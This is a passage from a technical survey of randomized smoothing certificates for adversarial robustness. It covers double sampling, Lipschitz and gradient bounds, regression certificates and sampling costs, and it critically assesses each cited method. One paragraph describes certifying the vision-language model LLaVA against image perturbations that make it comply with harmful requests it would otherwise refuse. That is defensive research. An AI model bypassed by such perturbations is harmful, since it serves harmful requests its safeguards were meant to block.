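Dipole smoothing uses the directions of the errors but ignores their distance from x. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) accounts for distance by estimating the probability of the top class under both the smoothing noise and a second noise distribution, which may, for example, contain only the shorter noise vectors. If the network is right more often under the shorter noise, its errors tend to lie far from x.

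The certificate again comes from the worst classifier that fits the measurements. Write w₁ and w₂ for the densities of the two noise distributions and z for a position relative to x. The worst classifier returns 1 where

w₁(z − δ) ≤ λ₁w₁(z) + λ₂w₂(z),

and the two measured probabilities determine λ₁ and λ₂. Both distributions are spherically symmetric, so one-dimensional integrals and binary searches are enough to find the radius. With σ = 0.5, this took about 11 seconds per image on MNIST and 3 seconds on ImageNet, where drawing the samples took about 200 seconds.

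The second probability enlarges the certificate unless it equals the value that the worst classifier for the first probability would produce, because any higher or lower value rules that classifier out. A lower bound on each probability is therefore not always the worst case, so Li and colleagues compute an interval for each, find the least favourable pair of values within the intervals, and certify the radius for that pair. They divide the usual 100,000 copies equally between the two distributions. Each interval has a failure probability of α/2, and neither depends on d.

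For a two-class problem, one extra distribution can in principle make the certificate equal the true radius of the smoothed classifier. If the second distribution covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns the top class, the two probabilities identify that region completely. But choosing such a distribution requires knowing the region in advance.

### The claim of a radius that grows with √d

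The main theorem of Li and colleagues assumes what they call concentration, meaning that within a ball around x that holds a fixed share of Gaussian noise, such as half, the base classifier errs only on a set of zero volume. If this holds and d is large enough, double sampling certifies a Euclidean radius of at least 0.02σ√d, or 7.8σ for an ImageNet image. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink as images grow, so they present the method as a possible way around the curse of dimensionality.

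The theorem also needs non-Gaussian smoothing noise. In high dimension, nearly all Gaussian noise vectors have a length close to σ√d, so they form a thin shell at the edge of the error-free ball. A shift of length R adds about R² to the squared length of a typical noise vector, while the squared lengths vary by only about σ²√(2d). Once R is well above σd^(1/4), almost all of the shifted shell lies outside the ball. Li and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise, this assumption is not enough to certify a radius of c√d for any c above zero.

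They instead use a generalised Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

‖ε‖^(−2k) exp(−‖ε‖²/2σ′²),

with k just below d/2 and σ′ chosen so that the average squared length is still dσ². The lengths now vary widely. With the ImageNet setting, k = d/2 − 4, about 57% of noise vectors are shorter than σ√d. This majority keeps the vote above one half, and because many of these vectors are much shorter than σ√d, the cloud can move a distance proportional to √d before half of it has left the ball. A direct calculation for this setting gives a radius of about 0.29σ√d at large d, so the theorem's constant of 0.02 is very cautious.

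But the assumption is stronger than the conclusion. A ball that holds half of the Gaussian noise has a radius of about σ√d. If the errors inside it have zero volume, the base classifier is right almost everywhere within that distance, and the theorem certifies a smaller distance for the smoothed version. Ordinary networks have adversarial examples much closer to x than σ√d. At best, errors inside the ball are so rare that random noise seldom lands on them.

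Sampling cannot distinguish rare errors from none, so the certified radius stops growing with √d. Take a half-space classifier whose boundary is 4.5σ from x. With the ImageNet noise, only about 0.012% of copies fall beyond the boundary, so there is a 0.2% chance that 50,000 copies contain no error. The second distribution contains only shorter noise, which almost never reaches the boundary. A procedure with a failure probability of 0.1% therefore cannot certify more than 4.5σ, even when every copy is classified correctly, and this limit is the same for larger images. Certifying the theorem's 7.8σ would take at least 140 million copies, and the number needed for 0.02σ√d grows exponentially with √d. In simulations by Li and colleagues, sampling error also quickly suppresses the growth, although double sampling still certifies a larger radius than the value-only method with the same noise.

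The gains on real networks are moderate. The table shows the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least 2.0. Both methods use the same generalised Gaussian noise, 100,000 copies and networks trained on noisy images without further refinements.

| Dataset | Value-only | Double sampling |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 6.4% |
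| ImageNet | 13.7% | 18.7% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the second distribution was a generalised Gaussian with a lower noise level. This worked better than cutting off the longer vectors because errors on these datasets are less concentrated at long distances.

The table leaves out the strongest competitor, which combines ordinary Gaussian noise, strong training and a value-only certificate. Li and colleagues report that this combination gives similar or slightly better results than double sampling with generalised noise. They suggest that training methods designed for their double-sampling certificate could change this.

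Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, test how much the choice of noise matters by replacing the square in the exponent of the generalised Gaussian with another power, η. Under the concentration assumption, they prove the same 0.02σ√d bound for a range of η at or below 1, and the constants they calculate mostly improve as η falls.

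Real networks showed the opposite pattern: the noise that the √d theorem favours was the least effective. On ImageNet, the share of images certified at radius 2.0 with double sampling was 3.1% for η = 0.5, 18.8% for η = 2 and 20.7% for η = 8. Shu and colleagues attribute the reversal to networks not fully satisfying the assumption. Double sampling with ordinary Gaussian noise certified 21.5%, which they suspect is close to a ceiling for the whole family.

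### Several noise distributions

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* extends the idea by separating the noise that defines the smoothed classifier from the noise used to certify it. Predictions depend only on the smoothing noise, so any number of other distributions can be added for certification without reducing accuracy. Each one adds a known probability that the worst-case classifier must match.

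The paper proves that, with enough distributions, the certificate comes as close as desired to the true worst-case vote share. The proof divides space into small cubes and uses a uniform distribution on each. The certificate counts a cube as safe if the base classifier returns the top class there with probability 1, and treats every other cube as entirely wrong. As the cubes shrink, the safe ones fill the region where the classifier returns the top class. This construction recovers the base classifier, so it works for any smoothing noise, whereas Mohapatra and colleagues' theorem about derivatives recovers only the Gaussian-smoothed classifier.

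Neither theorem gives a practical method. The number of cubes grows exponentially with d, and dividing each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image into even two intervals would give about 10^925 of them. The proof also requires a probability of exactly 1 in a cube, which no finite sample can establish.

Prior knowledge of the decision boundary can reduce the number of distributions needed to a handful. If the boundary is a cone with its tip at x, two uniform distributions on balls of different sizes determine the cone's angle and therefore the whole classifier. A single distribution can give a far weaker result. If the errors form a very narrow cone and the noise is uniform on a ball of fixed radius, the smoothed classifier is almost perfectly robust, but the value-only bound on its vote share after a given shift tends to zero as d grows. This limit again holds the total length of the noise fixed,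 so it exaggerates the problem for ordinary smoothing.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that the value-only certificate could be improved for real decision boundaries. For uniform noise on a ball, this certificate can be tight only at points where enlarging the ball lowers the top-class probability. Across three networks, enlarging the ball's radius by 0.05 raised that probability for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The certificate is therefore too small at those points, but the experiment does not measure by how much.

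Another limitation of spherically symmetric distributions centred on x is that they show how the share of errors changes with distance but not with direction. In the example of random cells, 20% of the answers are wrong at every distance. A classifier whose errors all lie in one cone, covering 20% of every sphere around x, would give the same measurements. Under Gaussian noise in high dimension, that cone is nearly indistinguishable from a half-space, so the certified radius stays at about 0.84σ however many such distributions one uses. Dipole smoothing does slightly better on this example because it compares opposite directions.

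With n distributions, estimating each probability takes as many samples as estimating p, but the total sample budget and the allowed failure probability have to cover all n estimates. Computing the certificate is harder, because the worst classifier depends on n constants and every trial value requires new integrals in d dimensions. If the extra distributions are Gaussian, symmetry reduces each integral to two dimensions, the component of the noise along the attack and the length of the rest. If all the distributions are uniform, there are at most 2ⁿ candidate classifiers to check. The paper leaves the general problem of fitting the constants open and does not implement a certificate with several distributions.

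### A limit on the base model's slope

The worst-case classifiers so far all jump from 0 to 1. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) exclude such jumps by assuming a Lipschitz bound, a cap L on how much the base model's output can change per unit of distance. This requires smoothing the network's scores, which vary continuously between 0 and 1, rather than its labels, which jump and so have no finite L.

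The proof asks how steep the smoothed classifier can be at x when the average score is p and no score changes faster than L. The steepest case is a ramp. The score is 0 up to some position s₀, rises at rate L until it reaches 1, and stays there. The slope of the smoothed classifier is then L times the share of the noise that lands on the ramp:

L[Φ((s₀ + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(s₀/σ)],

where s₀ is the position that makes the average score equal to p. As L grows, the ramp becomes a jump and the formula returns to the earlier maximum, φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. For any finite L it is smaller, so the vote takes longer to fall to one half.

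For L = 4, σ = 0.12 and p = 0.8, the ramp is 0.25 wide, or about 2.1σ. Following the steepest possible descent from x to the middle of the ramp gives a certified radius of 0.99σ, compared with 0.84σ without the Lipschitz bound. Delattre and colleagues use a simpler formula, which divides Φ⁻¹(p) by the largest rate at which Φ⁻¹(g) can change near x. With that rate evaluated at x itself, the formula gives 0.98σ.

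The benefit depends on the ramp's width relative to the noise. At L = 6 and p = 0.8, the radius is 0.91σ when σ = 0.12. When σ = 0.5, the ramp is only a third of σ wide and the gain is about half a percent. Lipschitz bounds therefore help mainly at low noise levels, where the certified radii are small in absolute terms.

Only the average score has to be estimated from samples. Scores are not yes-or-no answers, so Delattre and colleagues replace the Clopper–Pearson bound with an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance of the sampled scores and does not depend on d. The hard part is proving a value for the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a valid bound. For LiResNet, which is designed to keep this product small, this product was 6 after training with noise of standard deviation 0.5. For an ordinary ResNet-110 trained with the same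 noise, it was about 10 billion, which makes the ramp so narrow that the certificate gains nothing.

Delattre and colleagues therefore used local estimates of L in their CIFAR-10 experiment with LiResNet. The resulting radii brought the certified accuracy closer to the accuracy measured under attack, but the authors describe them as approximations, not guarantees. They estimate L by searching for steep slopes near x, and such a search can miss the steepest one. The search also covers too small a region, because the theorem needs L to cap the slope where the noisy copies land. At σ = 0.12, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 6.7 from x, while the reported estimates come from within 0.15 of it.

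When a network has a proven Lipschitz bound L, averaging back-propagated gradients gives a reliable estimate of the smoothed gradient. For L = 6 and N = 100,000 samples, the typical error is at most L/√N, or 0.019, while the smoothed gradient at σ = 0.12 can be as long as 3.1. A certificate for a network like LiResNet could therefore use the estimated gradient as well as the Lipschitz bound, with far fewer samples than an ordinary network would need on large images.

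## Experiments on image classifiers and regression

In tests on trained networks, knowing the gradient enlarges a classifier's certified radius for Euclidean perturbations only slightly, even with over a million noisy copies per image, which is consistent with the proofs. The gains are larger for perturbations measured in the ℓ1 norm or confined to one colour channel. Zhang and Frank report that gradient information more than doubles the average radius in a regression task, but this depends on a noise level at which the network's outputs are close to random.

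### Digits of 49 pixels

Levine and colleagues tested their gradient-based certificate on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, because their pairwise estimator needs too many copies on larger images. They used 1,000 test digits, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, and gave both this certificate and the value-only one budgets of 10⁵, 10⁶, 10⁷ and 10⁸ copies per digit. They saw no significant gains below 10⁷ copies.

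This threshold exists because their estimator's upper bound on the gradient norm helps only when it is below the maximum that p already implies. The table gives the typical bound for a zero gradient on a 49-pixel image, calculated from their theorem.

| Copies | Typical upper bound on the norm | Highest p at which it can help |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 0.59/σ | None |
| 10⁶ | 0.33/σ | 0.73 |
| 10⁷ | 0.19/σ | 0.89 |
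| 10⁸ | 0.10/σ | 0.95 |

At 10⁶ copies, only digits that are hard for the network to classify and have nearly zero gradients can benefit. The threshold of 10⁷ is therefore due less to the value of the gradient than to the pairwise estimator, which is far less efficient than the two-batch one.

A second test reduced each digit to its ten principal components, the ten directions in which the images vary most. The certificate then had a slight positive effect at 10⁶ copies. The error depends on the dimension divided by the number of copies, so 10⁶ copies in ten dimensions give the same error as about 5 million in 49.

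The gradient had a weaker effect at σ = 0.12, because with less noise more digits have p close to 1, where even a zero gradient adds little. More noise strengthened the effect but lowered accuracy.

Levine and colleagues also tried a two-dimensional dataset, the Swiss roll, in which two classes spiral around each other. With 10⁸ copies per point, sampling error was negligible, but most radii barely grew because the value-only radii of the two classes already nearly touched along much of the boundary. Radii grew more for points in the middle of a class with the other class on several sides, because the smoothed classifier peaks there and its gradient is small.

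Tests this small can use enough samples to make the estimation error negligible, so they can measure how useful the gradient itself is for certification. They can't show how often a network for large photographs has a small smoothed gradient.

### Dipole smoothing on full-size images

Dipole smoothing classifies opposite noisy copies in pairs. Its sampling error does not grow with dimension, so Levine and colleagues could test it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used 500 images from each dataset with 10⁵ copies and 100 images with 10⁶. On CIFAR-10, it helped at every noise level from 0.25 upwards, even with 10⁵ copies. The improvements on both datasets were modest and were clearest with 10⁶ copies. They occurred mostly on images with small radii, as the theory predicts.

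The radius shrank slightly for images on which every copy was classified correctly, as expected from splitting α. With σ = 0.25 and 10⁵ copies, it fell from 0.953 to 0.947, or about 0.6%. The true loss was about the same on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and 10⁵ copies, although many recorded radii fell by more than 1%. Levine and colleagues traced the discrepancy to their code, which rounded radii to three significant figures and so recorded a drop from 1.91 to 1.89.

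The two methods used separate noise samples, which adds some scatter to the comparison. With 10⁵ copies and p = 0.8, chance typically changes the ratio of the two radii by a little under 1%. Close to p = 0.5, where the radii are tiny, it can change the ratio by tens of percent. The results at 10⁶ copies are less noisy for each image, but they come from only 100 images.

### Gradient norms on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

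Mohapatra and colleagues tested the gradient itself on full-size images, using the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained. They set α to 0.001, used noise levels from 0.12 to 1.0, and drew 200,000 noisy copies per image for CIFAR-10 and 1,250,000 for ImageNet. They again used the same number of copies for the value-only certificate. They plot certified accuracy against radius, where certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

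The Euclidean curves improved only marginally on both datasets, and sampling error is not the main reason. With these budgets, if the true gradient were zero, the two-batch estimator would typically give an upper bound of about 0.04/σ on its norm on either dataset, which is a tenth of the largest possible norm. At p = 0.8, that bound would raise the certified radius from 0.84σ to about 1.18σ.

The other curves help to explain why such gains were rare. On the same networks, Mohapatra and colleagues found significant gains for ℓ1 perturbations and for Euclidean perturbations of the red channel alone, so enough images must have had p low enough for the gradient to matter. If the gradients of those images had been close to zero, their Euclidean radii would have grown too. Most likely, the gradients were steep but spread over many pixels and all three channels. Near an uncertain image, the smoothed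 network would then behave rather like the half-space for which the value-only radius is already exact.

The ℓ1 gain is relative to the value-only radius for Gaussian noise. Smoothing with uniform noise still certified more images against ℓ1 perturbations, although it does poorly against Euclidean ones. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore claim the best joint performance when one model must withstand several kinds of attack. One of their NeurIPS reviewers found the ℓ1 improvement "somewhat limited" and considered single-channel attacks uncommon in practice. The reviewer also asked how they computed the ℓ1 baseline, since Cohen and colleagues never mention that norm. The natural choice is the Euclidean radius, because an ℓ1 ball lies inside the Euclidean ball of the same radius.

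For ℓ∞ perturbations, they tested on CIFAR-10 with 4,000,000 copies per image and obtained a small improvement over Gaussian smoothing. They say it exceeds the best ℓ∞ radius that existing methods can certify. But the proofs establish that limit only up to a constant factor, so a small gain does not show that the limit has been passed.

Most of the ImageNet gains were at small radii. To see whether larger budgets would extend them to larger radii, Mohapatra and colleagues kept the averages they had measured with 1.25 million copies and recalculated the confidence intervals for budgets from 200,000 to 6.4 million copies. With larger budgets, the ℓ1 gains reached larger radii, but never the largest. Mohapatra and colleagues did not draw the additional copies, so the calculation shows the effect of narrower intervals around fixed averages and leaves out the variation that real runs would have.

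An equal-budget comparison shows what the gradient adds for a given number of noisy copies, but not whether drawing that many was worthwhile. Raising the number from 100,000 to 1.25 million increases the largest value-only radius, reached when every copy is classified correctly, from 3.81σ to about 4.40σ. This increase of 0.59σ exceeds the 0.46σ that a known gradient can add to any Euclidean radius. For an image with p = 0.8, however, the extra copies hardly change the value-only radius, and they are better used to estimate the gradient if it happens to be small.

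### Later assessments

No one seems to have published an independent replication of these gradient experiments. The closest is a comparison by Li and colleagues, who copied the Euclidean curves from Mohapatra and colleagues because the code was not public. They judged the improvements small, especially on ImageNet, "despite the excessive sampling numbers", and contrasted them with the gains from double sampling at 100,000 copies. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because double sampling gained most with generalised Gaussian noise and the gradient-based certificate requires ordinary Gaussian noise.

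*[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) is a reproduction study of double sampling, done with code and advice from Li and colleagues. A survey, *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), concludes that using local information such as gradients adds a lot of computation to a procedure that already requires much of it, while the gains are bounded. That conclusion is fair for the Euclidean results but overlooks the ℓ1 and single-channel ones.

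### Predicting the rotation of a digit

Zhang and Frank report much larger gains for regression. Their main task is to predict the angle by which an MNIST digit of 784 pixels has been rotated. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed prediction moves by no more than 10 degrees. They used 100 test digits, 10,000 copies of each and a failure probability of 0.1, and compared three methods:

- a certificate based on the average and variance of the outputs and their known limits,
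- the same certificate with the gradient norm added,
- α-smoothing, an earlier method by Rekavandi and colleagues, in which α is the share of extreme outputs that the method discards.

With each method at its best noise level, the average radius was 0.210 with the gradient, 0.090 without it and 0.120 for α-smoothing. The ratio of 0.210 to 0.090 gives the headline gain of 2.33 times. But the first figure is for σ = 0.75 and the second for σ = 0.06, so they describe two different smoothed models. Comparing the methods at the same noise level separates the effect of the gradient from the effect of the noise:

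| σ | α-smoothing | Without gradient | With gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.078 |
| 0.12 | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.059 | 0.156 |
| 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.207 |

(The failure probabilities in this table are 0.05 with the gradient and 0.025 without it, which gives both certificates the same confidence bound on the variance.)

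Using the gradient more than triples the certified radius at σ = 0.75 but reduces it at σ = 0.06. A reduction should be impossible, because both certificates use the same variance bound and an additional constraint can only rule out bad cases. The reduction must therefore come from the numerical solution or from inconsistent estimates.

The pattern otherwise fits what the estimator can measure. At σ = 0.75, the standard error of the squared gradient norm is at most about 1% of the norm's largest possible squared value. At σ = 0.06, it is typically more than three times the largest possible squared value, because the outputs barely vary and the estimator does not subtract their average. The gain at high noise therefore appears to be real.

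The predictions it certifies are less impressive. Zhang and Frank trained the network without noise, and a radius of only 0.064 without the gradient at σ = 0.75 implies that its outputs for a typical digit have a standard deviation of at least 117 degrees, compared with 104 degrees for angles chosen uniformly at random. At σ = 0.06 the same calculation gives about 3 degrees. The failure of α-smoothing at high noise also suggests that the outputs are widely scattered. It requires slightly more than half of them to lie within 10 degrees of the prediction for the clean image, and it certified nothing at σ = 0.5 and above. The average of widely scattered outputs changes little when the image changes, so it has a small gradient and a large certified radius even if it is far from the right angle.

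Zhang and Frank nevertheless report that, with σ = 0.75, 95% of the digits were both predicted within 10 degrees and certified at radius 0.15. That is hard to reconcile with such scattered outputs. They describe the predictions they scored both as the original network's and as the smoothed model's. If they scored the original network, the 95% reflects its accuracy on clean digits, where its average error is 4.5 degrees, and not the accuracy of the smoothed model that the certificate covers.

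They also attacked the smoothed model at σ = 0.5 to test how conservative the certificates were. For 82 digits, the smallest successful perturbation was on average 3.4 times as long as the certified radius. For the other 18, the attack found nothing within a distance of 5. In two cases it succeeded inside the certified radius, which Zhang and Frank attribute to sampling error and consider consistent with 95% confidence. The attack and the certificate apply to different smoothed models, however, which could also explain these two cases. The attack targeted a circular average, in which 175 and −175 degrees average to 180, while the certificate covers the ordinary average, which is zero for those two angles.

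### Predicting age from a face

Zhang and Frank chose a second task to check that the gain did not depend on the circular output. They used a pretrained network to estimate age from 100 face images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 5,000 copies of each, a tolerance of six years and a failure probability of 0.1. The average radii were:

| σ | α-smoothing | Without gradient | With gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
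| 0.06 | 0.097 | 0.095 | 0.126 |
| 0.12 | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.239 |
| 0.25 | 0.147 | 0.396 | 0.617 |
| 0.50 | 0.526 | 1.054 | 1.520 |
| 0.75 | 0.817 | 1.651 | 2.152 |

All three methods do best at σ = 0.75, so their best results can be compared at equal noise. The certificate without the gradient doubles the radius of α-smoothing. About five eighths of the total increase from 0.817 to 2.152 comes from changing the method, and three eighths comes from adding the gradient.

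Even that smaller share is doubtful. For a face with an average predicted age of around 30, the standard error of the published gradient estimator is several times the largest possible squared norm at every noise level in the table. A valid confidence interval would exclude almost no possible gradient, so the certified radius should be about the same as without gradient information, but the reported radii are 30% to 56% larger. One possible cause is an overestimate of the norm, because the certified radius grows again as the norm approaches its maximum.

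The large radii at σ = 0.75 also come with lower accuracy, as Zhang and Frank acknowledge. The variance-only radius implies that the outputs for a typical face vary by less than a year under this noise. For 59 of the 100 faces, however, α-smoothing certified nothing, which means that about half or more of the outputs were over six years from the prediction for the clean image. The network probably returns much the same age for any face with this much noise added, which would explain the large radii, since a constant output is perfectly robust.

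The two tasks do not show how the gain depends on input dimension, because the digits and faces differ in network, tolerance and budget as well as in size. The budget tests vary the number of copies for only one digit and one face. Zhang and Frank also tried three simple functions of two variables, with 5,000 samples per point, and obtained average radii 8% to 141% larger than those of α-smoothing. Those tests had no variance-only version, so they do not show how much of the increase came from the gradient.

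### Why regression shows the larger gain

The choice of baseline explains much of the advantage over α-smoothing for ages. It doesn't explain the gain for digits, because there α-smoothing at its best noise level beat the variance-only certificate. The two methods also guarantee different things: α-smoothing keeps the output near the base model's prediction for the clean image, while Zhang and Frank's certificate keeps it near the smoothed prediction. The variance-only certificate is a closer counterpart than α-smoothing to the value-only certificate in classification. Compared with the variance-only certificate, using the gradient still tripled the radius for digits at σ = 0.75.

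The main reason is the size of the tolerance. For a short perturbation of length R, the variance C of the outputs limits the output's movement to about √C·R/σ. If the gradient is also known to be zero, the limit falls to about √C·R²/(√2σ²). Because the second limit depends on the square of R/σ, knowing the gradient helps most when the tolerance is small compared with the spread of the outputs, √C. With a tolerance of 10 degrees and a spread of 117, knowing that the gradient is zero would raise the radius from 0.085σ to 0.34σ, a factor of four.

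A classifier gains just as much under the same conditions. At p = 0.543, the vote can fall by 0.043 before it reaches one half, which is the same fraction of the spread of the answers as in regression. A zero gradient would raise the radius from 0.11σ to 0.45σ, again by a factor of about four. Classification experiments rarely show this because the threshold is fixed at one half and the images with the largest radii have votes far above it. At p = 0.99, the greatest possible gain is 11%. In regression, the experimenter sets the tolerance, and a tolerance of 10 degrees at σ = 0.75 makes a typical digit comparable to an image whose vote is barely above one half.

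## Measured costs of certificates that use only the class probability

Most practical certification is slow even though it doesn't use the gradient. Nearly all the time goes into forward passes, which each run the network on one noisy copy of the image. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites about 110 seconds per ImageNet image from Cohen and colleagues' tests with 100,000 copies on a single graphics card, or more than 1,500 hours for 50,000 images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image and 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a data-centre card. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer, one CIFAR-10 image took over 11 minutes even with a compact network.

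Estimating the gradient adds little work per copy but needs more copies. The 1.25 million that Mohapatra and colleagues drew for each ImageNet image would take about 26 minutes at the speed Lin and colleagues measured. Several methods now estimate p with far less computation than 100,000 copies require, which makes the gradient's extra computation harder to justify.

### How much radius a smaller budget loses

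The simplest saving is to draw fewer copies. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng worked out the resulting loss of radius in 2024, and Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, restate and extend the result. With n copies, the Clopper–Pearson bound typically lies about z√(p(1 − p)/n) below p, where z is 3.29 at α = 0.001. The expected radius is therefore

R(n) ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p − z√(p(1 − p)/n)).

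For p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, the square root is 0.0126, so the bound is about 0.758 and the radius is 0.70σ. If p were known exactly, the radius would be 0.84σ. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets. The approximation fails when every copy receives the same class, so the column for that case uses the exact bound, α^(1/n). The times are scaled from Lin and colleagues' ImageNet measurement.

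| Copies | Radius at p = 0.8 | Radius if all copies agree | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44σ | 1.50σ | 0.12 s |
| 1,000 | 0.70σ | 2.46σ | 1.2 s |
| 10,000 | 0.80σ | 3.20σ | 12 s |
| 100,000 | 0.83σ | 3.81σ | 124 s |

For a whole dataset, Seferis and colleagues derive a rule of thumb. If nearly all images have p above 0.7, the average radius is a fraction

1 − 1.64z/√n

of what unlimited sampling would give. That is 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 98% for 100,000. They say the same ratio holds for single images, but that is only roughly true. The constant 1.64 would be 1.3 at p = 0.9 and 5.0 at p = 0.6, and images on which all copies agree lose more than the rule predicts. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 costs those images 35% of their radius.

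Seferis and colleagues tested the rule on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. An attacker can alter an image so that the model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. They added noise to the image, kept the text fixed and had a second language model label each answer harmful or harmless, which turns the problem into two-class smoothing. The average radius with 100 noisy copies was about half the radius with 10,000, close to the predicted 49%. Certified accuracy fell by about 15%.

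Four data-centre cards processed 50 copies in about 1.6 seconds, barely longer than a single answer takes, because they ran the copies in parallel. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and a thousand took 38 seconds. At that rate, the usual 100,000 copies would take more than an hour.

Seferis and colleagues correct for the labelling model's mistakes. If it mislabels a share ε of answers and labels a share q "harmless", the true harmless share is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). This is at least q when q is above one half, so they conclude that ignoring the errors is safe. The argument assumes that the labeller mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate. A labeller might instead label 20% of harmful answers "harmless" and make no mistakes on harmless ones. If 45% of answers are truly harmless, it would label 56% "harmless", and the certificate would wrongly cover a model whose answers are mostly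 harmful. The certificate would still hold for the labelled output, but that is less useful than a guarantee about the answers themselves.

### Stopping early

Using the same number of copies for every image wastes copies on easy ones. To show that the radius is at least σ, we only need to show that p exceeds 0.841. If the first 40 copies all receive the right class, that is enough, because the chance of this would be below 0.001 if p were 0.841 or less. If p is 0.85, reaching the same conclusion takes about 16,000 copies.

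We can't recompute the Clopper–Pearson bound after every copy and stop once it is high enough, because each check is another chance for a lucky run to produce a false certificate. We can instead fix the number of checks in advance and divide α among them. With ten checks, the number of copies needed rises from 40 to 54. A confidence sequence provides bounds that hold at every sample size at once, so we can check as often as we like.

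Some confidence sequences come from an imaginary game in which a gambler bets against the claim that p is at most 0.841, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly 0.841. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 0.001 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 1,000, so reaching that sum is grounds for rejecting the claim. A gambler who staked everything on each copy being right would reach it after 40 correct copies in a row but would lose everything at the first error, so practical versions stake less.

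The interval can also be made slightly tighter. Counts are whole numbers, so the Clopper–Pearson method rarely uses all of α. For example, with α = 0.001, at least 42 of 50 copies must agree to show that p exceeds 0.61. The chance of that at p = 0.61 is only 0.0004, but also accepting 41 would raise it to 0.0012. A rule that randomly accepts 41 some of the time can use exactly 0.001.

Lin and colleagues credit Voracek's *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) with bringing optimal intervals and confidence sequences to smoothing. In their tests, Voracek's betting method cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, with almost no change in certified accuracy.

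Park and colleagues saved less with a stopping rule inspired by Voracek's. After every 1,000 copies, it predicts whether more copies would raise the radius by over 1%. On CIFAR-10, it used an average of 7,281 copies out of a possible 10,000. Finding the radius to within 1% is harder than answering a yes-or-no question about it. They also compute an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound at the end, ignoring that the data determined when to stop, so the stated α is no longer exact.

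### Replacing the samples

Three methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling, but each gives a weaker guarantee. They are Laplace-bridged smoothing, RRISE, and the proxy certificates in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026).

| Method | Passes per new image | Certified accuracy (ordinary smoothing in brackets) | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
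| Voracek's betting method | Varies | ImageNet, radius 0.5: 45.6% (45.4%) | Every input, with high probability |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 1, plus derivatives | ImageNet, radius 0.5: 58.2% (45.4%) | Nothing about the real smoothed classifier |
| RRISE | 1 | Tiny ImageNet, radius 0: 27.4% (28.0%) | Average over clean inputs |
| Proxy certificate | 51 | ImageNet, radius 0.14: 48.5% (56.1%) | Average over inputs, even if attacked |

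### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with a formula. They run the network once on the clean image to get the features that feed its last layer, then differentiate to find how each feature changes with each pixel. Treating the network as linear around the image, they calculate how noise in the pixels would spread the class scores. They then fit a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one, and draw 100,000 samples from it. Drawing them takes little compute because it doesn't involve the network. The share of draws in which the top class wins replaces the vote share in the usual Clopper–Pearson bound and radius formula.

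This took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet, with much of the work going to the derivatives. In the same time, the networks could have classified roughly 7,000 noisy copies on CIFAR-10 and 8,700 on ImageNet. By the rule of thumb above, that many copies would give about 94% of the average radius from unlimited sampling, with the full guarantee. The speedup is much larger on the Raspberry Pi, where the time fell from 691 seconds to 1.4.

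Lin and colleagues' own comparison undermines the high certified accuracy they report for networks not trained on noisy images. Ordinary smoothing of a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise certified only 8.4% of images at radius zero, while the Laplace-bridged version reportedly certified 75.2% at radius 1.0. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires p to be at least 0.977. If both accuracies describe the same network, as they appear to, then for two thirds of the images the formula puts p at 0.977 or higher, although 100,000 real samples could not show that it exceeded one half.

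The likely cause is the linear approximation. It is accurate for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector on a CIFAR-10 image has length 28. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the Dirichlet step but not on that of the linearisation, and their algorithm subtracts neither error from p. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the randomness of the Dirichlet draws. The result is better read as a fast estimate than as the statistically sound certification Lin and colleagues describe, and on this evidence the estimate is poor for networks trained without noise.

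### A network that predicts the vote

RRISE trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image how often the base classifier would choose each class on noisy copies of that image. Park and colleagues first run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and record the share assigned to each class. The surrogate starts as a copy of the base classifier, and they retrain only its last part to reproduce those shares.

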